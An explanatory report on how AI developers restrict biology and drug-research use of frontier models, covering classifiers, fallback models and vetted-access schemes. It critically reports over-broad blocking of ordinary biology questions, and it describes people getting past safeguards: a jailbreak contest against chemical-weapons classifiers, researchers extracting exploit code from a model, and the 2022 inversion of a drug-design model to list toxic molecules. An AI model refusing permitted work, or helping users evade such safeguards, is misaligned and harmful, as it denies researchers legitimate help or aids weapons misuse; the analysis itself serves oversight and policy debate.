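# Safety limits on frontier AI in drug research and the promise of medical progress

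## Why medicine and weapons research draw on the same AI skills

Frontier models, the most capable general AI models available at a given time, can read the biological literature, analyse laboratory data and suggest molecules. The companies that build them therefore expect large medical gains, but they also restrict what the models will do in biology, because much of the knowledge that helps a chemist design a medicine would also help someone design a weapon. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, called biology and medicine the greatest opportunity for AI to do good, but said its Fable 5 model was not yet usable for professional drug development. The company has since opened a route for vetted life scientists.

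Whether a company can promise to end disease and also keep its best model from drug researchers depends partly on what it promised. It also depends on how much the steps of drug research that a model could speed up overlap with the steps of developing a weapon.

### What the companies promised

The most detailed forecast of AI's medical benefits is *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei guessed that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. He expected this to bring reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, cuts of 95% or more in cancer cases and deaths, prevention of Alzheimer's and a doubling of the human lifespan. He wrote that he had no rigorous method for making the list and that it would almost certainly be wrong in the details.

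The 5 to 10 years begin only once "powerful AI" exists. Amodei defined this as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to work alone for weeks on a task, and running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026, or much later. Because the forecast has no fixed date, a company does not contradict it by restricting one model for some months.

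The tension arises because Amodei expects AI to speed up biology largely by increasing the rate of major discoveries. He argues that biologists make about one such discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, and that together these discoveries drive more than half of progress in the field. Scientists had known since the 1980s about the part of the bacterial immune system behind the gene-editing method CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Amodei infers that talent limits the rate of such discoveries more than laboratory time does, and that powerful AI could raise the rate at least tenfold. He thinks a hundredfold increase may be possible, but is very sceptical that a century of progress could fit into one year, because cells and animals take time to grow and many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones.

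Amodei says that AI has to be a "virtual biologist" that designs and directs experiments and invents methods, and that a tool for analysing data would not be enough. But in August 2026 Anthropic's list of fields blocked on Fable 5 included virology, toxicology and molecular design. A virtual biologist that could not work in those fields would be of limited use to a drug company.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has promised as much. In a 2025 interview reported in CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence*, he said the end of disease could be within reach in the next decade, and that AI might cut the time to design a drug from years to months or even weeks. He also runs Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company backed by Google's parent, Alphabet. When Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $2.1 billion in new funding, he said its mission was to "solve all disease". Isomorphic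 uses its own specialised models, both in its own programmes and with pharmaceutical partners. Google could therefore keep its promise under tight limits on a public chatbot more easily than Amodei could keep his.

In *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), OpenAI's board chair, Bret Taylor, announced that the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, would commit $25 billion to "health and curing diseases" and to protecting society against the risks of AI. He gave no deadline and did not say how the money would be divided between the two causes. In a later update, OpenAI said the foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year across life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and community programmes.

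### From a target to an approved medicine

Drug research usually starts with a target, most often a protein whose activity drives a disease. The next step, finding a molecule that acts on the target, can be hard. Most drugs work by fitting into a pocket on the target's surface, and for decades chemists could find no usable pocket on KRAS, a protein behind many cancers. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* (Stańczak and Niazi, 2026) recounts how a molecule that bonded to KRAS revealed a hidden pocket, and approved drugs followed.

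A general language model can help at this stage by reading papers and analysing genetic and protein data. Anthropic gave two examples in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). Benchling was using Claude to help researchers structure their data, and Biomni was using it to speed up biological data analysis and automate the design of experiments.

The next step is to find or design a compound that acts on the target, which chemists then adjust until it is strong enough, safe enough and possible to manufacture. Some specialised models already predict the shape of a protein, and others propose molecules to fit it. A language model can write the code that runs these tools, interpret their output and suggest what to make next. It is unclear how much AI has added so far. Stańczak and Niazi studied four cancer targets, including KRAS, and found that laboratory work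 and older computing methods had been decisive in every case. Generative AI, meaning models that propose new molecules, had not yet contributed to an approved or clinically successful drug against any of the four.

The candidate then goes through laboratory and animal tests. *The Drug Development Process*, from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), says these tests answer basic questions about safety. Models can help researchers drop dangerous compounds before testing them on animals. The review *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026) describes models that predict whether a compound will block a channel in the heart, a side effect that can cause sudden death. Their accuracy scores are above 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Another review, *From Algorithms to Assets* (2026), calls predicting toxicity a fundamental part of drug development that guides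 chemists in altering a molecule to remove or reduce the hazard.

Before testing the compound on people, the developer must send the FDA an application with animal and toxicity data, manufacturing information and plans for the human studies. The FDA has 30 days to review it, according to Biotility's *Drug Development Overview*, a University of Florida guide. Trials then usually run in three phases. Phase 1 tests safety and dose in a small group, phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works in patients, and phase 3 checks benefit and side effects in a much larger group. If the results are favorable, the developer submits everything to the FDA, which decides whether to approve the drug and keeps monitoring its safety afterwards.

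A language model can help write a trial plan or assemble an application, but it cannot make a patient's tumour respond sooner, and human trials often take years. Most of its scientific help therefore comes early, in choosing targets, designing molecules and predicting harm. A biology safeguard is most likely to block these early steps and has little reason to block planning for a phase 3 trial.

### Where the skills overlap

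Dual-use research is research whose methods or results can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Anthropic's example is captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Scientists developed it by isolating toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. The same biology explains why a sudden collapse in blood pressure can kill and why a controlled reduction protects the heart and kidneys. Live vaccines are a plainer example, because their makers have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against.

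Captopril is far from being a weapon of mass destruction, and nobody would restrict research on it today on those grounds, but the example shows how little the wording of a request can reveal about the user's intent. A pharmacologist and a poisoner could use identical words to ask which parts of a venom lower blood pressure, and how strongly. Knowing who is asking would help a company far more than reading the question more closely.

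A 2022 study demonstrated the overlap. Hendrix (2022) reported in *Researchers Warn AI for Drug Discovery Could Make Biochemical Weapons* that a Swiss government institute for defence against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons had invited researchers to a conference on the security risks of new science. They included a team from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small North Carolina company that used AI to look for drugs. The company had a model that generated and scored molecules, normally penalising any predicted to be toxic. For the conference, the team reversed that part of the scoring so that the model sought toxicity. In under six hours, it listed about 40,000 candidate toxic molecules.

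Tech Brew's *Drug discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022) described the change as a couple of tweaks to a tool the company already had. The team published the result in *Nature Machine Intelligence* with co-authors in Britain and Switzerland. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) presented it as a "wake-up call" for companies that use AI to find drugs.

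Stańczak and Niazi note, however, that the study was a computer exercise and that nobody synthesised or tested any of the molecules. The list consisted of predictions, and some were surely wrong. An attacker would still have had to obtain ingredients, make the compound without being poisoned or caught, and find a way to use it. The study also used a specialised model running on the company's own computers, so no restriction on a public chatbot would have prevented it.

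The worry about general language models is more about coaching than about lists of molecules. Anthropic argues that a capable model can help a person who gets stuck halfway through an unfamiliar procedure, which a website cannot do, by answering follow-up questions, interpreting results and passing on practical knowledge that seldom appears in print. A graduate student learning a laboratory method wants the same help. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* similarly says that reasoning over biological data, predicting chemical reactions and guiding experiments are skills that could serve cures or weapons. It adds that access to laboratories and sensitive materials remains a barrier, though not an absolute one.

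### How companies restrict a model

The main tool is the safety classifier, a smaller AI system that reads requests and answers and triggers a block when it detects restricted content. Anthropic trains its classifier using written rules about which biology is allowed. When the classifier detects such content on Fable 5, the system sends the request to a less capable model (a "fallback"), so the user gets a weaker answer instead of a refusal.

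Classifiers miss some dangerous requests and block some legitimate ones, and the wrongly blocked requests are called false positives. To miss fewer dangerous requests, a company may add a safety margin by having the classifier also block content that is very likely benign, which produces more false positives. The term can mislead in debates about drug research. When Anthropic tunes its classifier, it counts a block as an error only if the content is outside the restricted area, and in August 2026 that area included dual-use work such as toxicology. A chemist whose honest question about a toxic side effect was blocked would see a false positive, while Anthropic would count the block as correct. A company can therefore report a steep fall in false positives while drug researchers notice little change.

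The usual remedy is trusted access, in which a company gives vetted people or organisations a model with fewer restrictions. Anthropic outlined a version in October 2024 that would judge applicants on their general trustworthiness and on how beneficial their intended use was. In principle, vetting provides information about who is asking, which a classifier lacks.

To decide how strict to be, companies estimate uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a model than with other available tools. The estimate depends heavily on which tools are used for comparison. Anthropic's 2025 experiments compared people using Claude with people who had only the internet. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) compares a model with the tools that existed in 2021. Under this fixed baseline, a model still counts as dangerous after many rival models gain the same abilities. If the baseline were updated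 to include those rivals, the measured uplift would shrink even though an attacker could do just as much harm.

Each company also sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which its policy requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists its thresholds. Both companies distinguish help with known weapons from help with new ones.

| Threshold | Whom the model could help | What it could help them do | What the company says it will do |
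|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree | Make or obtain, and use, a chemical or biological weapon with serious potential for catastrophe | Maintain classifiers, controlled exemptions for trusted users, and security against theft of the model |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-funded team that would otherwise need one of the world's few leading specialists | Develop and use a new weapon, with consequences on the scale of COVID-19 or worse | Apply protections at least as strong to a wider set of uses |
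| OpenAI, High | Anyone with basic relevant training | Create a known biological or chemical threat | Put safeguards against misuse in place before release |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or no one at all if the model can run the equipment itself | Develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole production of a regulated or new one | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |

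As written, OpenAI's response at the top level is the stricter of the two because it stops the model's development as well as its release. OpenAI was still using the framework in August 2026, when it wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that an upcoming model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity.

Drug researchers are affected most when AI safeguards extend from known weapons to novel ones. A company worried about novices can aim its classifiers at a small body of knowledge about recognised threats. In 2025 Anthropic described its classifiers as blocking "a narrow class of potentially harmful information". A skilled team trying to invent a new weapon would ask about protein design, toxicity and how a compound behaves in the body. Pharmaceutical companies ask about the same things, so the more a developer worries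 about such teams, the more of ordinary drug discovery its safeguards have to cover.

The overlap is closest in laboratory automation. Amodei's virtual biologist would run experiments by controlling laboratory robots. OpenAI's Critical level covers a model that can produce a biological threat without human intervention once it is connected to tools and equipment. A model able to make and test new medicines on its own would have many of the skills needed to reach that level, whatever its developer intended it for.

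## What Anthropic blocked and whom it later admitted

In May 2025 Anthropic aimed its biology safeguards at amateurs trying to make a weapon, and it expected few other people to notice them. In June 2026 it launched a model that routed almost every biology question to a weaker model. It loosened that block over the rest of 2026, for patients, students and doctors in August and for a small group of vetted life scientists from September.

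### A narrow filter with hand-picked exceptions

Anthropic introduced the 2025 safeguards with Claude Opus 4, then its strongest model. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company wrote that it had not established whether Opus 4 could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain a weapon of mass destruction, but that it could no longer rule this out. Opus 4 had done clearly better than an earlier Claude model on tests that stand in for weapons work, and some outside testers found it different in kind from anything they had tried before. Anthropic switched on the stronger protections as a precaution and kept studying whether the model needed them.

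To build the classifiers, Anthropic sorted possible uses into those that were prohibited, those that were clearly permissible, and those that might be permissible but were also relevant to weapons. It trained the classifiers on synthetic requests and answers of each kind. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic thought an amateur would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it aimed to block sustained coaching rather than single facts that anyone could look up. Such a filter was unlikely to block a pharmacologist's question about a receptor.

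Anthropic still had to trade some security for convenience. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public contest in which people tried to get answers to eight chemical-weapons questions past an earlier set of classifiers. Of the 339 who succeeded on the first question, only four got through all eight, taking about 50 hours on average. Anthropic cautioned that the classifiers it deployed might be easier to beat, because they were smaller and it wanted fewer false positives.

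Anthropic also admitted that its protections were weaker when a user needed only a little guidance, and against routes to a weapon that it had not focused on. It considered both cases less likely than an amateur who needed months of coaching. But a skilled team might need only a little help, and a year later Anthropic was much more worried about skilled teams.

Researchers could ask for an exemption if the filter blocked their legitimate work. Anthropic granted exemptions manually to organisations it already dealt with, after checking that they were legitimate, kept their information secure and had followed its usage rules. An exemption turned off certain classifier actions but left monitoring in place, and Anthropic could turn the classifiers back on if it saw misuse. Anthropic also hired firms to watch for leaked access keys, particularly those of exempted organisations, because anyone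 who stole one could use the exemption.

An AI company can vet users by hand when its filter stops very few people. In June 2026, Anthropic applied a filter that covered most of biology, so nearly every drug company needed an exemption and Anthropic had to build an admissions system it had not needed before.

### Fable 5 launches without most of biology

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was for the public. Claude Mythos 5, which had some safeguards lifted, went first to a small group of organisations that defend software and infrastructure against hackers. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier the company had considered a model of this class too disruptive for any existing safeguards.

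Anthropic said in the launch post that Fable 5 would pass most biology and chemistry requests to Claude Opus 4.8, its next most capable model, and tell the user each time. The company had long blocked a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons but was no longer certain that this was enough. Its models had become better at real scientific tasks, and it was now worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with highly risky research.

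Anthropic's example came from gene therapy. Doctors use small viruses called adeno-associated viruses to carry genes into a patient's cells, and an altered version is useful only if its outer shell still assembles. Anthropic asked its models to predict how genetic changes would affect assembly, using candidates that the company Dyno Therapeutics had developed but not published. Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for the task. Anthropic saw the result as promising for gene therapy but also as a warning, because the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

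The test is better evidence of the promise than of the danger. Anthropic itself called shell assembly the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting, and a person who can predict it for a gene-therapy carrier is still far from having a working pathogen. The result does show that a general model can pick up a specialist's skill without anyone intending it, which makes it hard for a developer to list the dangerous abilities in advance and block only those.

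Anthropic said that Fable's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The figure covers all users and all blocked subjects, including cybersecurity, so biologists could have triggered the safeguards in most of their sessions without raising the average much. In the model's system card, Anthropic reported that Fable 5 scored about as well as Mythos 5 wherever the classifiers did not trigger. A drug researcher could therefore use the full model to write software but got a weaker one for most of the science.

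pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a backlash from AI researchers once they learned that Fable 5 would reroute questions about biological and chemical research. A day after the launch, The News International published *Why Anthropic’s Mythos-class Claude Fable 5 refuses to answer basic biology questions* (2026). "Refuses" was a little unfair, because Opus 4.8 would normally answer instead, but Fable 5 did block basic questions. Anthropic later acknowledged that it had deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked.

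In its launch post, Anthropic reported that its own protein designers had sped up parts of drug design about tenfold with Mythos 5, but no outside drug researcher had that version on launch day. Anthropic said some biomedical researchers and companies would be able to join a trusted access scheme "in the coming weeks" and would get the model with its biology and chemistry safeguards removed and its cybersecurity safeguards still on.

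### The export-control order

Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that on 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw both models. ERP Today's *life sciences AI* ties the ban to cybersecurity. According to Digit.fyi, Anthropic said the restrictions came after Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that other models, including its own Opus 4.8, could find the same flaws.

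The government approved Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations on 26 June. Fable 5 returned to general use on 1 July, but Mythos 5 remained limited to approved US organisations.

The order cut off drug researchers along with everyone else, although it had nothing to do with biology. For nearly three weeks, they could not use Fable 5 for programming and data analysis. The order affected their biology questions much less, because Fable had been sending most of those to Opus 4.8, which the order did not cover.

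The delay to trusted access may have mattered more. Anthropic had promised biologists access during the weeks when it could not offer the model to anyone, and it did not announce the first participants in its new life-sciences scheme until September. It is unclear whether the order caused the wait, since vetting takes time anyway. But the government remained involved after the order ended. Anthropic developed the scheme with US officials and needed to coordinate with them before admitting organisations abroad.

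### What moved in August

On 7 August Anthropic replaced the classifier behind most of the complaints. It had rewritten the rules that separate allowed from restricted biology, describing harmless uses in much more detail, and had asked internal and external experts to comment. It produced new training examples from the revised rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that the new version still generally triggered on harmful requests and on dual-use research. Blocked requests now went to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8.

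Biology requests can be placed on a line from plainly harmless on the left to plainly harmful on the right. Requests to the right of the classifier's boundary go to the weaker model. Anthropic wants to catch all dual-use requests, so with a perfect classifier it would put the boundary exactly where dual-use research begins. Real classifiers confuse similar requests, so Anthropic puts the boundary further left. The strip between the boundary and the start of dual-use research is the safety margin.

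The width of that strip depends on how well the classifier can tell neighbouring requests apart. In June it did this poorly, so Anthropic needed a very wide strip, which included people's questions about their own blood tests. After retraining the classifier, the company could move the boundary to the right without expecting to miss many more dangerous requests.

| Kind of request | Examples | Fable 5 at launch | Fable 5 after 7 August |
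|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless or very likely harmless | Interpreting lab results, understanding symptoms, learning biology | Mostly sent to Opus | Mostly answered by Fable, with some still sent to Opus |
| Dual-use | Virology, toxicology, molecular design | Sent to Opus | Sent to Opus |
| Clearly harmful | Help with making a biological weapon | Sent to Opus | Sent to Opus |

Anthropic said that in its own testing, the update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. A month later, in *Made with Fable 5.1*, it described the same improvement as an 85% drop in how often the safeguards fired on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If both descriptions fit one measurement, nearly all the fallbacks in that test came from elementary questions, and the figure shows almost nothing about how the update affected professional scientists.

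Suppose, for example, that Fable had 1,000 biology fallbacks a day, 900 from people asking about symptoms or homework and 100 from drug researchers. If the new classifier let through 850 of the 900, fallbacks would fall by 85%, but all 100 requests from the drug researchers would still go to Opus.

Anthropic openly presented the update as helping patients, students and healthcare professionals doing clinical work, not drug developers. Some of those gains are medical, since a doctor who gets better answers about a patient may treat that patient better. But none is the kind of discovery on which Amodei based his forecast of a century's progress in a decade.

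The company also defended launching with such a broad block. It said the alternative was to hold the model back until the safeguards were much better, which would have delayed everyone's access by weeks or months. Programmers and office workers would have waited because of a biology problem that did not concern them. Biologists would not have gained from the delay either, because they could not have used the new model for biology during that time under either plan. On this comparison, the broad block looks clearly better than waiting.

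That is a good argument for launching with a broad block but a weaker one for keeping it, because once most paying customers have the model, a company has less commercial reason to hurry for the few who don't. Anthropic took about two months to fix the problem for the general public and at least three months to admit its first life scientists, though it always described the stricter treatment of professional research as temporary.

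Anthropic could also have launched with the narrow filter of 2025. It rejected that option because it had found in its own assessments that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant uplift, and because the model outperformed experts on some highly complex biological tasks. It cited the 2026 threat assessment in which US intelligence agencies judged that several states probably maintain active offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Anthropic argued that such users know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research.

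The threat from state weapons programmes is an awkward justification for a filter on a public chatbot. Such programmes already have trained specialists and laboratories, and they can use other developers' models or set up a respectable-looking company. The filter will slow them only if Fable offers their scientists something they cannot get elsewhere. Anthropic believes Fable does. If so, the narrow filter, which Anthropic built to stop amateurs, would have been the wrong tool. But a company that fears professionals who hide their identity also has to find out who its users are.

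### Admitting life scientists

Anthropic announced the Life Sciences Verification Program in September 2026, when it released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The program gives vetted professionals access to Mythos 5.1 with safeguards meant for professional research and development. Anthropic kept all the other safeguards on, so a biologist in the program does not also get access to the model's hacking capabilities. Everyone else's life-science research questions continued to go to Opus.

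In June, Anthropic planned to give researchers the model with its biology and chemistry safeguards removed. In September it offered them more permissive safeguards instead, which suggests that vetted scientists could still trigger a block.

The scheme covers Claude's Opus and Sonnet models as well as Mythos, which means that the weaker models also have some biology blocked by default. A chemist whose question Fable passes to Opus may run into another filter there. Permission to use Opus without that filter could help such a chemist nearly as much as access to Mythos.

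Teams can reportedly get access for their standard work, which they renew every year, or for a single high-risk project, which they renew every six months. The split makes sense because routine protein design at an established drug company needs less supervision than work on a dangerous virus. But drug projects last for years, so a vaccine developer in the high-risk group would have to renew repeatedly, with no guarantee of keeping access.

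Few people could join the scheme at first, and R&D World described it as invitation-only. Anthropic said it had enrolled the first participants together with the US government, but did not say how many. Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations. Laboratories in other countries could not use the strongest version, however good their safety records, although Anthropic said it was working with the government to admit international partners as quickly as possible. Anthropic itself did not have to wait for access, and *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that the company opened its own biology laboratory that month.

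There was reason to be cautious about credentials. The people described in CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, published the same month, were scientists. The wrong people could easily pass a check that looked only for a doctorate and a laboratory address, so Anthropic also needs to see what users do after it admits them.

Since June it has done this partly by requiring all traffic on Mythos-class models, including Fable, to be kept for 30 days. An attacker can spread a dangerous project over many innocent-looking requests, and a classifier that checks each exchange separately may miss the pattern. Anthropic promised not to train models on the stored data, to log every time a person looks at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

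This is a real drawback for a drug company, whose requests may include the structures of compounds it has not yet patented. Many firms would rather not leave those on another company's servers for a month, especially when that company has begun designing drugs itself. Anthropic's answer is a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which stores the records in the customer's own cloud account, where software checks them for misuse. By default, the customer does any human review. This protects trade secrets well but is less reassuring about a rogue employee, whose own colleagues would review the alert.

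Anthropic planned to introduce the system in stages from the autumn. In the meantime, it let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 without retention, but it was stricter with Mythos. On its product page for *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the successor it released in November, it offered a temporary exception from retention only to customers in its cybersecurity scheme who already had one. It made no similar offer to life scientists.

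By September, Anthropic's restrictions had clearly moved ahead of its written policy. The company tested whether Mythos 5.1 could help make chemical or biological weapons, using expert testers, automated tests and an exercise that paired biologists with AI specialists. It concluded that the model was more capable than Mythos 5 but still short of the next risk tier in its Responsible Scaling Policy, but it kept the safeguards that restrict research biology. Anthropic was thus already blocking most professional life-science work on its public model, although its policy calls for protections over a wider set of uses only at a higher level of danger.

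This was a precaution, as in 2025, and there is a case for it. Tests of dangerous ability are imprecise, and a company that waits for a clear result may discover the danger too late. But the 2025 filter was narrow and hardly affected researchers. The 2026 precaution kept most drug researchers from using the best available version of Claude, so Anthropic needs stronger evidence of danger to justify it than it did in 2025.

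### From a broad block to a paused release

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November under the same arrangement. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), it said organisations doing beneficial biomedical research could apply for Mythos through its recently expanded life-sciences scheme. Being able to apply was an improvement on having to be invited. Both versions cost the same, so vetted users paid nothing extra for Mythos.

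Anthropic's test results give a rough idea of what unvetted scientists were missing. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of AI agents doing scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. The company attributed the gap to tasks that triggered Fable's safeguards. The gap is small because few of the tasks involved restricted biology. A medicinal chemist, who works on such tasks all day, would lose far more.

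Anthropic published no score for Fable 5.2 on protein design, which is closer to drug research. Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% on a 24-hour test of designing new binders, which are molecules (here usually small proteins) that attach to a chosen target. Mythos 5.1 had scored 79.1%. Opus 5.5, the cheaper model that Anthropic recommends for most work, scored 82.6% with its safeguards off, so by November it was better at this task than Mythos 5.1, the restricted model of two months earlier.

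This creates a problem for the fallback system, which relies on the model receiving a blocked request being much less able to help an attacker. As Opus catches up, Anthropic has to either put stronger filters on it or accept that the fallback gives attackers more help than it used to. The help an unvetted drug researcher gets will then depend increasingly on Opus's filters and less on Fable's classifier.

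Three weeks later, on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. It had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to work on security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

Anthropic had faced much the same choice in June, when a new model was ready but its filters were not precise enough. It released that model with most of biology blocked so that other users would not have to wait. This time the pause would make everyone wait, but anyone who had access to Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2 kept it. A six-week delay in training is also short compared with the years a medicine spends in clinical trials.

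The pause could even benefit life scientists. It applies to general release, and since the first Mythos, Anthropic has given vetted organisations versions of its models that the public could not use. If it does the same with the next model, approved drug researchers could get it before programmers do. Researchers outside the scheme would have to use Fable 5.2, with its biology filter, until the pause ends.

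## How OpenAI and Google give drug researchers access

OpenAI opened a biology model to drug companies about five months before Anthropic announced its scheme for life scientists. *Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 16 April, presents GPT-Rosalind as a model for biology, drug discovery and translational medicine, which turns laboratory findings into treatments. OpenAI built a separate model for advanced biology and offered it only to organisations it had approved, whereas Anthropic had relied mainly on filtering what its public model would discuss.

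### A model trained to answer

OpenAI explained the design most fully on 3 June, when it released GPT-Rosalind-5.5, an updated version made by training its general model, GPT-5.5, further on life-science data. According to OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company trained this model, unlike GPT-5.5, not to refuse sophisticated biology questions. OpenAI's main safeguard was controlling who could use the model.

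OpenAI still trained both models to refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. Ordinary drug research should fall well outside that limit. OpenAI's tests of GPT-Rosalind-5.5 include predicting whether a drug candidate is toxic, and toxicology was one of the fields Anthropic still blocked on Fable 5 two months later.

On its flagship models, OpenAI supplements the model's own refusals with automated monitors that can block an unsafe answer in real time, much as Anthropic's classifiers do. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, again listed blocking among the company's general safeguards. OpenAI left real-time blocking out of GPT-Rosalind-5.5, so a monitor can't mistakenly block an answer to an approved chemist. But if someone gets the model to give dangerous help, no second system will block the answer.

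OpenAI also chose not to train GPT-Rosalind-5.5 specifically on virology or on making biological threats. The model scored slightly below GPT-5.5 on troubleshooting virology experiments (51.2% against 53.7%), but one to seven percentage points higher on the company's four tests of useful research. So a developer can try to improve a model for drug chemists without improving it for people who work with dangerous viruses. The virology gap is far too small to serve as a safeguard, though, because GPT-Rosalind-5.5 started with what GPT-5.5 had already learned. OpenAI rated the model High for biological and chemical risk, but below Critical.

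### What an applicant has to show

OpenAI vets organisations and lets them choose which of their scientists get the model. It looks for a legitimate life-science mission, a credible use for the model, proper oversight of research and the ability to control access. *Request access*, OpenAI's application form for the preview, was more specific. Applicants needed a way for people to report misconduct, controls against misuse by their own staff, and a named person responsible for safety. Their research had to have a clear public benefit, such as advancing biomedical science or improving public health. The person who submitted the form then had to show a government ID and give basic information about the business.

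Applicants outside government also go through business verification and compliance screening, which OpenAI uses to keep out fraudulent applicants and those it cannot clearly identify. These checks would probably catch a shell company with no history, but they would be much less likely to catch a disloyal scientist at a real company with a laboratory. OpenAI therefore also makes customers responsible for their own staff.

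Customers must restrict the model to authorised people with a legitimate need, give them only the access their work requires, and remove them when the need ends. They must also train new users and guard against misuse by insiders. OpenAI's help page *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, which gives the rules as of November, tells administrators of large workspaces to leave the model off for ordinary members and turn it on only for an approved group.

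This spares OpenAI from checking thousands of scientists at a large drug company, which knows its employees better than OpenAI could. But the safeguard then depends on the customer's security department, and OpenAI may not learn that a customer has become careless until something goes wrong.

OpenAI also limits approved customers to internal work. They may build the model into their own research tools but not into a product for outside users. A firm that sells laboratory software could use GPT-Rosalind for its own research but could not offer it to customers through that software. Otherwise, the model would be available to people whom neither OpenAI nor an approved employer had vetted. The rule also prevents small biotechnology companies that buy most of their software from easily getting access that way.

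### Catching misuse afterwards

OpenAI does not block GPT-Rosalind-5.5's answers in real time, so it has to find misuse afterwards. On this model, its automated classifiers flag suspicious activity instead of stopping it. The company combines their results with signals from the account or organisation and information from the customer. Where it can, it has specialists review activity that may be high-risk.

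The reviewers consider whether the work still fits the purpose that OpenAI approved. If a company approved for cancer research began asking how changes to a respiratory virus affect its spread, the questions would look odd, though they might be routine for a vaccine developer. OpenAI can tell the two apart because it knows each customer's stated purpose.

OpenAI also watches for changes at the customer, such as unresolved security problems, a new group of users or a different use of the model. If it is worried, it can ask for information, monitor the customer more closely, require it to fix a security problem, or narrow or revoke its access. OpenAI watches for hacking as well, because GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is about as capable at cybersecurity as GPT-5.5, or slightly weaker, and a drug company has little reason to ask for malware.

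Revoking access cannot undo an answer that someone has already received. A reviewer would have time to notice an amateur who needed months of coaching, but a skilled team could get the few answers it needed before anyone looked. Amateurs are also the least likely to pass OpenAI's vetting, while an expert at a respectable institution has a good chance. The system is therefore weakest against skilled users, the group that worried Anthropic most in 2026.

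OpenAI can also review some customers' use more closely than others'. It says the review process depends on how the customer has set up the model and what information OpenAI has. If a customer arranges for OpenAI not to store its prompts, OpenAI has less to review. OpenAI says approval for GPT-Rosalind does not by itself include such an arrangement.

### From an American preview to two tiers

OpenAI initially offered GPT-Rosalind only to qualified enterprise customers in the United States, according to Lab Manager's *OpenAI Launches GPT-Rosalind to Accelerate Research and Drug Discovery*. Early users included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna, and the Allen Institute, a nonprofit research organisation.

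In late May, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* that it would sponsor access for trusted developers working on defences against pandemics and biological attacks. It also opened the model to selected US government and allied partners. Qualified developers anywhere in the world could apply.

One of the first participants, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, develops screening that helps DNA manufacturers detect dangerous orders, including orders for sequences nobody has seen before. Another recipient was the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development and aims to have vaccines against new epidemic threats available within 100 days. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory planned to use GPT-Rosalind in a system that screens altered enzymes, both for treatments and for studying emerging threats. All of this work requires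 detailed questions about pathogens or altered proteins. A strict content filter would probably block the people building these defences, whereas an access scheme can let them ask such questions.

In June OpenAI extended the preview to eligible organisations worldwide, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind* names Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of diabetes and obesity drugs, as one of them. Three months later, Anthropic was still offering Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations. OpenAI ended the preview on 11 September and began charging its published prices on 5 October.

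University scientists waited longer for their own scheme. On 15 October, OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* announced sponsored access for eligible academic laboratories. The plan covers only US universities, and the head of the laboratory or a designated lead has to apply. Approval covers only the laboratory that applied, not the rest of its university. The plan also excludes the programming interface, which a laboratory would normally use to connect a model to its own automated software.

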